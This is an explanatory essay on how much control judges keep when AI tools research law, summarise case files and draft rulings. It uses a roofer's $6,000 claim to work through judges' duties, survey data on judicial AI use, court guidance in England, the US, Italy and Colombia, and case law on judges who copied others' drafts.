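# Judges' control over AI-generated court proceedings and their duties of review

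## Where AI enters a judge's work and what control means

Judges in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for law, summarise long files and, in some courts, write the first draft of a judgment. AI already informs judicial decisions extensively in China, Brazil and Argentina, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), a lecture by the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Most of the newer tools use a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in response to a request. When enough of these tools are linked, they form an automated proceeding, in which software takes in the law and facts of a case and produces the analysis and a proposed ruling. The judge then approves, changes or rejects that ruling. Lawyers, judges and researchers disagree about how much control the judge still has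 at that point, and the answer depends on what happened at each earlier step.

### One case from filing to ruling

Suppose a roofer sues a homeowner for an unpaid bill of $6,000. The homeowner answers that the roof leaked and that she wants to deduct the $2,500 another firm charged her to repair it. Local law allows the deduction only if she first gave the roofer a chance to come back and fix the work. She did, and her email asking him to return is one of the forty attachments to her answer.

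The judge has to find the contract rules on defective work and the rulings that apply them. An AI search tool takes the question in ordinary words and returns an answer that cites cases. Many of these tools use retrieval, in which the system searches a document collection and passes the passages it finds to the language model. The tools are quick enough to use in court. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, researched a question with AI during a hearing.

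The well-known danger at this step is hallucination, in which an AI system presents invented content, such as a non-existent case or quotation, as real. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. A less noticed problem is that the tool's ranking determines which precedents the judge reads, even when every case is real. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that Brazil's rules on court AI still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

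To find the facts, a judge reads the contract, the photographs, the repair bill and the emails, and works out what happened. Software can transcribe a hearing, summarise the attachments and arrange the events in a timeline. One judge in the federal survey called such summaries a huge time saver. Another had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified. Someone who knows the file may notice an invented witness, but an omission leaves no false statement to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that a summary containing only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving others out. In the roofer's case, a summary that omits one email makes a justified deduction look unjustified.

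Analysis applies the law to the facts, for example to decide whether the homeowner gave the roofer his chance and what follows if she did. Language models can do this too. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges and followed the law more accurately than they did. The paper leaves open whether this made the model the better judge, because it followed the law about as strictly as a group of students had, and few people would want those students as judges.

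Judges also use AI for drafting. US federal judges are trying it on jury instructions and procedural histories, Bloomberg Law reported. Some Brazilian courts go further. A manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges allows AI in practically every stage of preparing a decision, from first reading the file to writing and revising the judgment, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. In São Paulo, Judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho moved to a civil court in 2025 intending to use AI on its enormous and repetitive caseload, and worked out a new workflow with the staff. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that this is not blind delegation because he has always insisted that the team check everything.

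That leaves the decision, $6,000 or $3,500, and the reasons that explain it to the losing side and any court of appeal. In *Promises and Perils* (2025), Judge Choe-Groves of the US Court of International Trade and her law clerk, Johns, write that a judge must understand the facts and the law before writing the first word of a draft, then weigh the arguments and evidence and decide. They think AI tools can assist at every stage. In an automated proceeding, though, the draft comes first, with an outcome and reasons, and the judge forms a view while reading it. A language model can write fluent reasons for either sum, so their fluency is weak evidence that the sum is right.

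Software can also run the whole sequence with no judge present. In *Ready Jurist One* (2025), a research benchmark, a language model presides over a simulated civil trial and addresses the plaintiff and defendant in turn. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) says AI could manage repetitive small claims in practice, with the parties entering their claims and objections on digital forms and keeping a right of appeal to a human judge. If the homeowner had never answered, the court would have even less to weigh and could give a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond.

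European law treats much earlier steps than these as significant. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) note in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* that the EU's AI Act counts certain court uses as high-risk, including systems for researching and interpreting facts and for applying the law to them. A tool can therefore count as high-risk without proposing a ruling.

### Formal and effective control

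A judge has formal control when only the judge's act makes the ruling binding. Effective control also requires that the judge can notice a wrong result and does change it.

Suppose the software in the roofer's case misses the email and drafts a decision awarding the full $6,000. The draft states the law correctly. It says the roofer had no chance to make repairs, and from that it follows that the homeowner gets no deduction. The judge reads the draft carefully, confirms that every case it cites exists, and signs. The homeowner would owe nothing under the draft without that signature, so the judge has full formal control. But the judge lacks effective control, because nothing in the draft could have revealed the mistake and the judge never opened the file containing the email.

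Real courts have come close to this. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed the authorities nor the trial court noticed that they did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated.

Effective control can also fail when the judge has everything needed to see the error. A judge with the email open on the desk may still accept the draft out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Heavy caseloads make both failures more likely. One judge in the federal survey, who had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases pending at any time, thought chambers were unlikely to uncover fake cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel did so first. Another worried that, when editing a human assistant's work, they might gloss over a nuance they would have caught by doing the work alone,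 and expected AI to multiply that risk. Part of the problem is therefore older than AI, since judges have long signed text that clerks drafted, and the law has long treated that text as the judges' own.

### The duties that go with each step

The input duty makes the judge responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the law and facts given to the machine. It applies to the first two steps, gathering the law and finding the facts. In the roofer's case, the judge would have had to make sure that all forty attachments reached the software in a form it could process. For automated analyses of evidence, *The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) proposes a similar check of whether the input data is complete, relevant and accessible, and whether an independent expert could verify the result.

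The review duty is the judge's responsibility to check the AI's output against the law and the case file. It begins once the AI has produced something, and it covers the analysis, the draft and the written reasons. The judge who signed for $6,000 checked the law but not the file.

The decision duty is the judge's responsibility to reach the outcome by his or her own judgment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that an advisory committee of New York's court system has given advice that touches both this duty and the duty of review. The committee advised that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate AI output before relying on it.

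A judge can meet one of these duties and fail another. A judge who compares a draft with the whole file and finds no error, but signs only because the software recommended that result, has reviewed the case without deciding it. If the judge instead thinks hard about the outcome but relies on a summary that nobody checked, the judge has made a decision, but the summary may not match the case the parties brought.

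### How many judges use AI

Judges' everyday use of AI, at least in the United States, falls far short of automated proceedings. The best figures come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a Northwestern University team working with a sitting federal judge. They drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 active federal judges, taking the same proportion of each type (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals), and emailed them a questionnaire in December 2025. Of the judges sampled, 112 (22.3%) replied.

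Of the judges who replied, 61.6% use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, many of them only occasionally. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% use one daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% never do. The judges lean towards tools made for lawyers, with 38.4% having used the AI research functions of Westlaw, a legal database, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

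The survey also asked about tasks, and 110 judges answered. Set against the steps of a case, their answers look like this:

| Step in the case | Nearest task in the survey | Share of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the law | Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Finding the facts | Review, search and analyse documents (several tasks combined) | 31.8% |
| Analysis | Inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting and reasons | Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
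| Drafting and reasons | Edit documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Decision | Make decisions | 1.8% |

AI is used mainly in the steps that supply the material for a ruling, where an omission is hardest to detect from the finished text. Two judges (1.8%) reported using AI to "make decisions", but the questionnaire did not define that phrase.

Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. On the question about tasks, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", but only 38.4% never use any of the listed tools. Fifteen of the judges who chose that answer had said earlier in the survey that they use at least one of those tools rarely, monthly or weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight or infrequent use as the reason. Some judges may also not think of an AI-assisted search as using AI, in which case surveys of this kind will undercount AI use.

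Staff use of AI also matters because judges sign what their chambers produce. Judges reported more AI research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and a few admitted that they did not know what their staff did. A third of judges allow AI in chambers, including 7.4% who encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. Judges apply these labels loosely. One who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and one who encourages it bars it from generating the content of orders or opinions. 45.5% of judges said that their court administration had provided no AI training.

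Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but this assumes that the 112 judges who replied resemble the 390 who did not. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of the 390 used AI, to about 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on the judges who did not reply. The survey could overstate use if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or understate it if users kept quiet out of embarrassment, a few months after federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew faulty orders that staff had drafted with AI. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support any estimate for appeals courts. The survey is also a year old, and the technology changes quickly.

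The National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states that same autumn, according to its *Judicial use of generative AI*. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all 13 used generative AI and were known early adopters, and that they found it most useful for administrative work such as planning courses and drafting speeches. Because they were early adopters, the interviews don't show what percentage of all judges use it.

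Figures from other countries rarely measure the same thing, though Brazil's come closest. In a 2024 survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, about half of Brazil's judges and court staff had some experience with generative AI, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juízes Brasileiros* (2026). CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) found that 33 courts, or 64.7% of those that answered, had AI in operation by December 2025. Information technology staff filled in most of those forms, so the count shows what courts have installed but not much about how judges use it. Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026) reported this December that newer CNJ data point to a surge in judges' use and that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it.

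The minister Sackman (2025) told Parliament in *Courts* that judges in England and Wales have secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, though having access does not mean they use it. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the judiciary's own guidance treats AI as potentially helpful for summaries and administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Among American federal judges, legal research is the most common use of AI.

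The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) cites a much higher figure from a UNESCO survey across 96 countries, in which 44% of judicial operators used AI tools and 9% had received training or guidance. The survey included prosecutors and, according to DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026), took place in late 2023, so it does not show how judges use AI in 2026.

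### Four views of control

One view is that judges keep control if they check the machine's work and sign it, because they remain personally responsible for it. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, on judges' personal responsibility "for all material produced in their name". Some respond that judges must do certain judicial tasks themselves, however carefully they check the machine's work. Others rely on records, disclosure and the parties' chance to object, arguing that a litigant who can see how the software reached its result may catch what the judge missed. Under the most permissive view, a machine would decide first, at least in routine cases, and a human would step in when a party challenges the result.

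They disagree about who is responsible for the law and facts given to the AI, whether human reviewers catch its mistakes, and what happens to the ruling, the parties and the judge when reviewers miss them.

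## The view that a judge who checks and signs keeps control

Supporters of this view argue that a ruling binds the parties because a judge adopted it by signing, no matter who wrote the first draft. If the judge in the roofer's case reads all forty attachments, finds the homeowner's email and changes the $6,000 in the software's draft to $3,500, few would doubt that the judge decided the case. Supporters think the same is true if the draft proposed $3,500 from the start and the judge, after the same reading, changed nothing. Browning (2025), a retired Texas appeals judge, writes in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* that ultimate responsibility will always remain with the "flesh-and-blood judge", whatever the technology can do.

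The signature establishes who is responsible for the ruling, but it doesn't show that the judge made up his or her own mind. Only the checking can show that, so the strength of this view depends on how thorough a check it requires.

### The guidance for England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) sets out the judges' own rules in England and Wales. It covers judges, their clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff.

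Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance makes no exception for text from software or staff. If staff use AI in their work for a judge, the judge should discuss it with them and make sure they use it appropriately.

Judges "must always read the underlying documents". AI may assist, but it cannot replace the judge's direct engagement with the evidence. This rule is fairly new. An earlier version of the guidance, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance*, omitted it, stating only that judges are personally responsible and then that they need not usually describe their research or preparatory work. The addition matters a good deal in the roofer's case, because the judge who signed for $6,000 had confirmed every citation but never opened the email.

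Judges must also check that any information from an AI tool is accurate before they use or rely on it. The guidance warns that wrong answers "are not infrequent", and that what AI models produce about the law is often based heavily on American and historic law. It lists incomplete information as a risk, along with inaccurate and outdated information. Only a judge who knows the file can notice what is missing, so the accuracy check depends on the rule about reading.

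The guidance accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but advises against it for legal research and analysis, because research may turn up new information that the judge cannot verify independently and public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. An automated proceeding involves both, so the guidance gives little support to a judge who wants to check and sign a complete machine-made ruling. However, the objection to analysis concerns the public chatbots of October 2025 and may not last. *Judge AI*, the experiment in which a model followed the law more accurately than human judges did, is already evidence against that objection.

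The October 2025 text is still the latest version, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Lord Justice Birss issued the statement on 9 October 2026 to complement that text. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its central rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. Pilots have covered summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and tested how much human checking each tool needs.

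Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that the statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Checking the output does not lift this limit. Supporters of checking and signing can accept the ban on determining outcomes, since a proposed ruling determines nothing until the judge approves it. The ban on displacing reasoning is harder to reconcile with using a finished AI draft. If a judge reads the AI's reasons, finds no fault in them and adds none, the judge has verified the output, but it is unclear whose reasoning the ruling contains.

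In June 2026 Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice would trial AI assistants that analyse case material and conduct legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. This plan is compatible with the list of tasks only if judges can independently verify what the assistants find.

### The Sedona guidelines for American judges

The best-known American counterpart is *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines written by five judges and a computer science professor who is also a lawyer, in a working group of the American Bar Association. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published the guidelines. They express the six members' own views and do not bind any court.

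Dixon and colleagues start from the principle that judicial authority belongs to judges alone, who remain solely responsible for their decisions. They say that when a judge has used AI on an order or opinion, someone must always check the result for accuracy. They also warn that checking can go wrong through automation bias, or because the AI's answer fits what the user already believed. They add that an AI tool can bring in outside information that the parties have had no chance to rebut.

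The guidelines' list of possible uses is longer than the English one. It includes legal research with a tool trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. It also includes drafting routine administrative orders, summarising exhibits and briefs, building timelines, editing draft opinions, and checking whether the parties have misstated the law or left out relevant authority. The list does not include writing the first draft of a decision on the merits, although it is not presented as exhaustive.

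The guidelines have no equivalent of the English sentence on reading the underlying documents. A judge could follow them by confirming that each statement in a summary of the roofer's file is true, even if the summary left out the email.

Dixon and colleagues published the guidelines in volume 26 of the *Sedona Conference Journal* and asked for regular updates. One of the six, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel, has since set out a stricter method for his own chambers. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) divides the work into ten phases and bars AI from the first, in which the judge reads the briefs and the record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the analysis. The software then prepares a neutral memo with no conclusions, and the judge tests how well it handles the case by asking for the best argument on each side. The software writes a draft only after the court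 has chosen a position, following the result and reasons in the judge's prompt. Near the end, a human confirms that the record supports every factual assertion.

Schlegel recommends this method for narrower matters and warns that some commercial tools struggle with large records. Within those limits, Schlegel gives a persuasive account of how a judge can use AI-drafted text and still make the decision. The judge has a view before seeing a draft and can compare the draft with it. But the method differs greatly from an automated proceeding, in which the software proposes the outcome and the judge reads afterwards.

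### Judges who copied a party's text

Judges sometimes copy their rulings from the winning side, so long before language models existed, courts had to decide whether a judge's adoption of a text matters more than who wrote it. Three rulings are the main legal support for the view.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a schoolteacher sued a city that had chosen a younger man over her to run its recreation programmes. After the trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding sex discrimination and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings to match. The lawyer submitted long findings, the city objected to them in detail, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's. An appeals court overturned the ruling in the teacher's favour. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it and saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's own conclusions.

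The justices also stated a broader rule that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's findings, and an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. Under that standard, the appeals court must let the trial court's account of the evidence stand if it is plausible in light of the whole record, even if the appeals court would have weighed the evidence differently.

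The English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013) involved far more copying. A trading firm sued a father and son for debts on their accounts. After the trial, the judge, Simon Brown, issued the closing argument of the firm's barrister as his judgment, altering it slightly but keeping even its structure. The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice", according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013).

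New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) sets out the Court of Appeal's test. A judge may make extensive use of a lawyer's submissions, even in the reasoning that decides the case, with proper acknowledgement. The judge must then make clear that he or she fully considered the opposing submissions and exercised independent judgment. Brown narrowly passed this test. Further or Alternatively's *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013) explains that only about 6% of the written judgment was in his own words, but those words showed that he had weighed both sides.

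The father and son lost their appeal, which challenged how the judge had written the judgment but not the underlying claims, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. They still had a real grievance. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) says the fault is that the judge appeared not to have really engaged with the losing party's arguments. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, thinks a litigant has good reason to complain when a judgment largely repeats the opponent's prose, even if the judge acknowledges the source.

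The Canadian case concerned a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. Of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment, 321 reproduced the family's closing submissions without acknowledgement. The provincial appeals court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that the judge had reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), disagreed. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartiality. Copying rebuts that presumption only if it would convince an informed, reasonable observer that the judge never "put her mind to the evidence and the issues" and so reached no independent, impartial decision. The court held that the presumption stood because this judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, changed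 the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

The Supreme Court then examined the judge's findings and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants, mostly because the evidence did not show that their alleged negligence had caused the injury. So a ruling that passed the legal test for independent judgment was still wrong on most of the case. The copying may not have caused those mistakes, since judges who write every word themselves also misjudge causation.

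York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) finds it hardly surprising that the court accepted copying when judges are short of time and resources. But a few months before *Cojocaru*, Alberta's appeals court sent back judgments that consisted of excerpts from both parties' written arguments, according to ABlawg's *Judges of first instance are not mere scribes* (2012). Copying from both sides avoids favouritism but does not explain why the judge preferred one of them.

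### Applying the tests to a machine's draft

In *Anderson*, the trial judge announced the result before asking for a draft, and the losing side responded to the draft before it became final. In an automated proceeding, the draft comes before the judge's decision, and the homeowner would see the text only once it bound her. A judge who signed the software's draft unchanged would have to rely on the broader rule about findings adopted word for word.

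Under that rule, an appeals court could still correct the error in the roofer's case. The email is in the file, and a court that read it would probably be convinced that the trial judge had made a mistake. The harder case is one where the roofer testifies that he never received the email and the draft includes a finding that he is telling the truth. Appeals courts almost never overturn such a finding, largely because the trial judge could watch the witness. If software drew the finding from a transcript and the judge adopted it without thinking about the witness, that reason for deferring to the judge no longer applies, but the rule as worded would still protect the finding.

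Under the English test, a court looks for signs in the judgment that the judge considered both sides. A language model can easily produce those signs. Its typical draft sets out each party's argument and gives a reason for rejecting one of them, so it would look more balanced than Brown's judgment did. The judges in *Crinion* could also compare the judgment with the barrister's document and see what Brown had added. Parties have no copy of a machine's draft, and judges in England and Wales do not usually have to describe their preparatory work. The public record would therefore not show whether a judge had rewritten half of the draft or changed nothing.

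The Canadian test creates a similar difficulty, because a reasonable person can weigh only the circumstances that become known. A homeowner who suspected that the judge had merely clicked "approve" would need evidence from inside chambers, such as how long the judge had the draft open before signing it.

Supporters of the view can fairly answer that courts presume judicial integrity because they could not function if every loser could challenge how the judge worked. If the ruling is wrong, the loser can appeal, as four defendants in *Cojocaru* did successfully, and the appeal works the same way whoever wrote the draft. But an appeal only protects people who can afford it and can identify the error, and the homeowner, with $2,500 at stake, may be unable to do either.

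### The comparison with law clerks

A clerk's draft resembles a machine's draft more closely than a party's brief does, because the clerk has no stake in the case and the parties never see the draft. As supporters picture it, the judge studies the case and tells the clerk the result and the main reasons. The clerk then researches and writes a draft, which the judge questions and edits before issuing the opinion under the judge's name alone. Supporters argue that if this is legitimate, it should not matter that software did the writing.

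The comparison with a clerk fits Schlegel's method, since the software receives the result and the reasons just as a clerk would. An automated proceeding is more like a clerk who reads the file alone, picks the winner and hands over a finished opinion. A judge who signed that opinion after checking its citations would also have a weak claim to have decided the case. The comparison therefore supports some uses of AI but leaves the most ambitious, the automated proceeding, in doubt.

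One objection is that a judge can question a clerk. A judge uneasy about the roofer's draft could ask which attachments the clerk read and why the clerk thought the homeowner never asked the roofer to come back. The clerk can remember doing the work, so the answer is evidence of how the draft came about. A language model will also answer, but it generates new text rather than recalling the work, and Dixon and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions.

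A defender of this view can reply that a judge doesn't need the machine's memory. The judge can ask for the page that supports each statement and read it, which is better evidence than a clerk's assurance. Schlegel suggests asking the software which facts one party emphasises and the other ignores, a question that might well have brought up the homeowner's email. This reply works for everything the software received, but it fails if the email never reached the software, for example because the attachment was a scan that it could not read, whereas a clerk would probably mention an unreadable attachment.

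Critics also object that a clerk, unlike software, answers for errors. A clerk who invented a precedent could expect to be fired, and so has a strong reason to check the draft before the judge sees it. Supporters reply that the judge, not the clerk, has always answered to the parties and still does. Schlegel thinks judges need to take particular care. Lawyers who make mistakes face sanctions, he told the ABA Journal in *How do judges use generative AI*, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

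Supporters of this view are right about legal responsibility, but they overlook the practical value of a second reader. A careful clerk catches mistakes early, and a court loses that check when it replaces clerks with software. Keeping clerks doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught, however. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew orders that staff had used AI to prepare after litigants pointed out errors, including made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes.

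Software also drafts faster than a clerk. A clerk can draft only so many rulings in a week, which limits how many the judge has to check. Software removes that limit, but the judge still reads at the same speed.

### A partisan draft and a neutral one

The rulings on copied judgments invite the further objection that a machine's draft is harder to check than a party's brief. Everyone knows which side a brief favours, so a judge who copies from it can read it with suspicion, and the other side has usually had a chance to attack the same arguments. A machine's draft appears neutral, so it is not obvious what the judge should suspect. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists, as one sign that a submission was written by AI, text that seems highly persuasive at first but on closer inspection contains obvious substantive errors.

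Supporters can reply that a lawyer drafting for a client has a strong reason to leave out an inconvenient email, while software does not. If Canadian law tolerates 321 paragraphs from a family seeking millions of dollars, it is hard to see why text from a source with no stake in the result should be worse. The parties have no opportunity to answer the software's draft, but they have never had an opportunity to answer a clerk's draft either.

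Both halves of that reply are sound, but they rely on different safeguards. Courts could tolerate the copied brief partly because an opponent had been able to contest it, and they tolerate the clerk's private draft partly because the judge can question the clerk. A machine's draft that goes straight to the judge has neither safeguard. The judge's own knowledge of the file is the safeguard that remains, so the English rule on reading the underlying documents supports this view more than the signature does.

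Reading is also the slow part of the job. Vos predicted in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI will speed up judicial work and deliver justice at more proportionate cost. But a judge who reads all forty attachments before approving the draft ruling in the roofer's case saves only the time it would have taken to write it. The courts under the most pressure to use AI therefore have the strongest reason to skip the reading.

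## The view that some judicial tasks must stay with the judge

A judge who opens the software's draft in the roofer's case and then reads all forty attachments will probably find the homeowner's email. Some judges and scholars think even this judge has left out part of the job, because deciding a case includes choosing which questions to ask and working out the answers, and the software did both before the judge began to read. In their view, a judge cannot meet the decision duty by review alone, however thorough, so certain tasks must stay with the judge.

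### Deciding a case and approving a draft

The argument for this view starts from how judges make up their minds. A judge reads the file, weighs the documents against one another and tries to write down reasons, and each step can upset the one before. A judge who writes that the homeowner never asked the roofer to come back has to find evidence for it, and may instead find an email in which the homeowner did ask. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when its reasoning fails as they try to put it on paper.

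A finished draft settles many of these points before the judge sees the file. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, calls them "micro-judgments" in *Invisible Judgments*. Her examples include which filing to read first, how to put events in order and which precedent is closest. None is a ruling, but each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see, so by the time a judge sits down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened". Most current AI tools make all these choices in seconds and show the user only a polished answer, which she considers far more dangerous than hallucinations.

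In his essay *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (May 2026), Artigliere, a retired Florida trial judge, warns that AI can frame the issues so persuasively that the reviewer stops asking whether another framing fits the record better. If the draft in the roofer's case focuses on whether his work caused the leak, for example, a judge checking it will compare the photographs with the repair bill. The judge may never ask whether the homeowner gave the roofer a chance to fix the roof, although local law makes the deduction depend on that. Artigliere writes that checking afterwards "is necessary, but it is not enough", so he wants lawyers and judges to exercise judgment during the work, when they choose the materials, write the prompt and ask what is missing.

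If that is right, approving a draft is a different act from deciding. A judge deciding a case asks who should win, while a judge approving a draft asks whether anything is wrong with the text. The two questions lead to the same ruling in an easy case but may not in a close one. If the roofer testifies that the email never reached him, a draft awarding $6,000 and a draft awarding $3,500 could both pass a careful check, and the outcome would depend on which one the software wrote. The judge would be deferring to the draft much as an appeals court defers to a trial judge's findings. This part of the argument is hard to answer because it applies even to a judge who catches every error.

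There is good but indirect evidence that judges' decisions move towards a starting point they have been given. Dominguez Braswell cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges by researchers at Cornell and Vanderbilt universities. In one test, judges estimated the damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a hopeless request to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million from the judges who had not seen the request, even though the $75,000 minimum had nothing to do with the injury.

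That experiment tested the effect of a number, though, and a reasoned draft might influence a judge more or give the judge more to argue with. Judges also get starting points from the parties' briefs and their clerks' memos, without any AI. Dominguez Braswell admits that she could not reconstruct every small choice she accepts from a clerk. She still sees a place for AI in judges' work, but wants software that prompts the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, records the judge's first inclination and shows it again later for comparison.

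### Laws that reserve decisions to judges

Italy has put this view into statute. When courts use AI in judicial activity, Article 15 of Law 132, the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), reserves to the magistrate (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle related administration. Until the EU's AI Act applies in full, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts.

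The article reserves to the magistrate "every decision on" interpretation and the assessment of evidence, and Italian scholars disagree about what this wording allows. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, compares it with the government's original bill, which allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying work and for searching case law and scholarship. The final text drops "exclusively" and reserves decisions on interpretation and evidence rather than the tasks themselves, as the bill did. Galgani takes this to mean that AI may help anywhere in a case so long as the magistrate answers for what he or she decides. Other Italian scholars read the same words as an absolute ban on AI at the core of judging, which Galgani calls utopian. The law firm Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) describes AI's permitted role as support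 for the administrative and logistical management of the courts, which seems closer to the bill than to the law.

The two readings lead to opposite results in the roofer's case. Under the strict reading, the breach occurred when the software concluded from the attachments that the roofer had no chance to make repairs. Under Galgani's, the judge who considered that conclusion and signed the ruling made every reserved decision, even if the decisions were poor. Article 15 also sets no consequence for a breach, so it leaves open whether the homeowner could have the ruling set aside.

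Colombia's Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 of 2024 that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. The case concerned a 2023 decision in which a judge in Cartagena ordered a health insurer to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees, and included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in the ruling. The Court found no breach of the right to due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned the decision before using ChatGPT. It also ordered the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidance. The resulting guidelines, written with UNESCO, require judges and staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision and, if so, which tools and how, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

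The same survey of court rules includes several other versions of the reservation. Canada's judicial council tells judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI, and Delaware's courts have a similar rule. Both allow AI to write a draft, provided the judge really decides. The High Court of Kerala, in India, goes further and prohibits using AI for legal reasoning as well as for decisions. South Korean guidelines, written by a research society within the courts, tell judges not to rely "exclusively" on AI to find facts and apply the law. A judge could claim to meet that standard after skimming the roofer's draft and checking one citation.

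The governor of California signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and forbids arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties can agree to use instead of a court, to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process". It does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, although the R Street Institute, an American think tank, described the version the state senate passed in January 2026 as doing so. For judges, the signed law only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit an existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and consider disclosing its use, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) explains.

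An earlier version of the bill would have made judges disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling, but legislators dropped that requirement in the summer. As a result, oddly, people who take a dispute to private arbitration in California will have a statutory promise that a human makes the decision, while people in the state's public courts will not, even though the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk for judges. The promise may be hard to enforce, because the final section on arbitrators sets no penalties. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, noted that an early version had no penalties for them either.

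### What the EU's AI Act requires of courts

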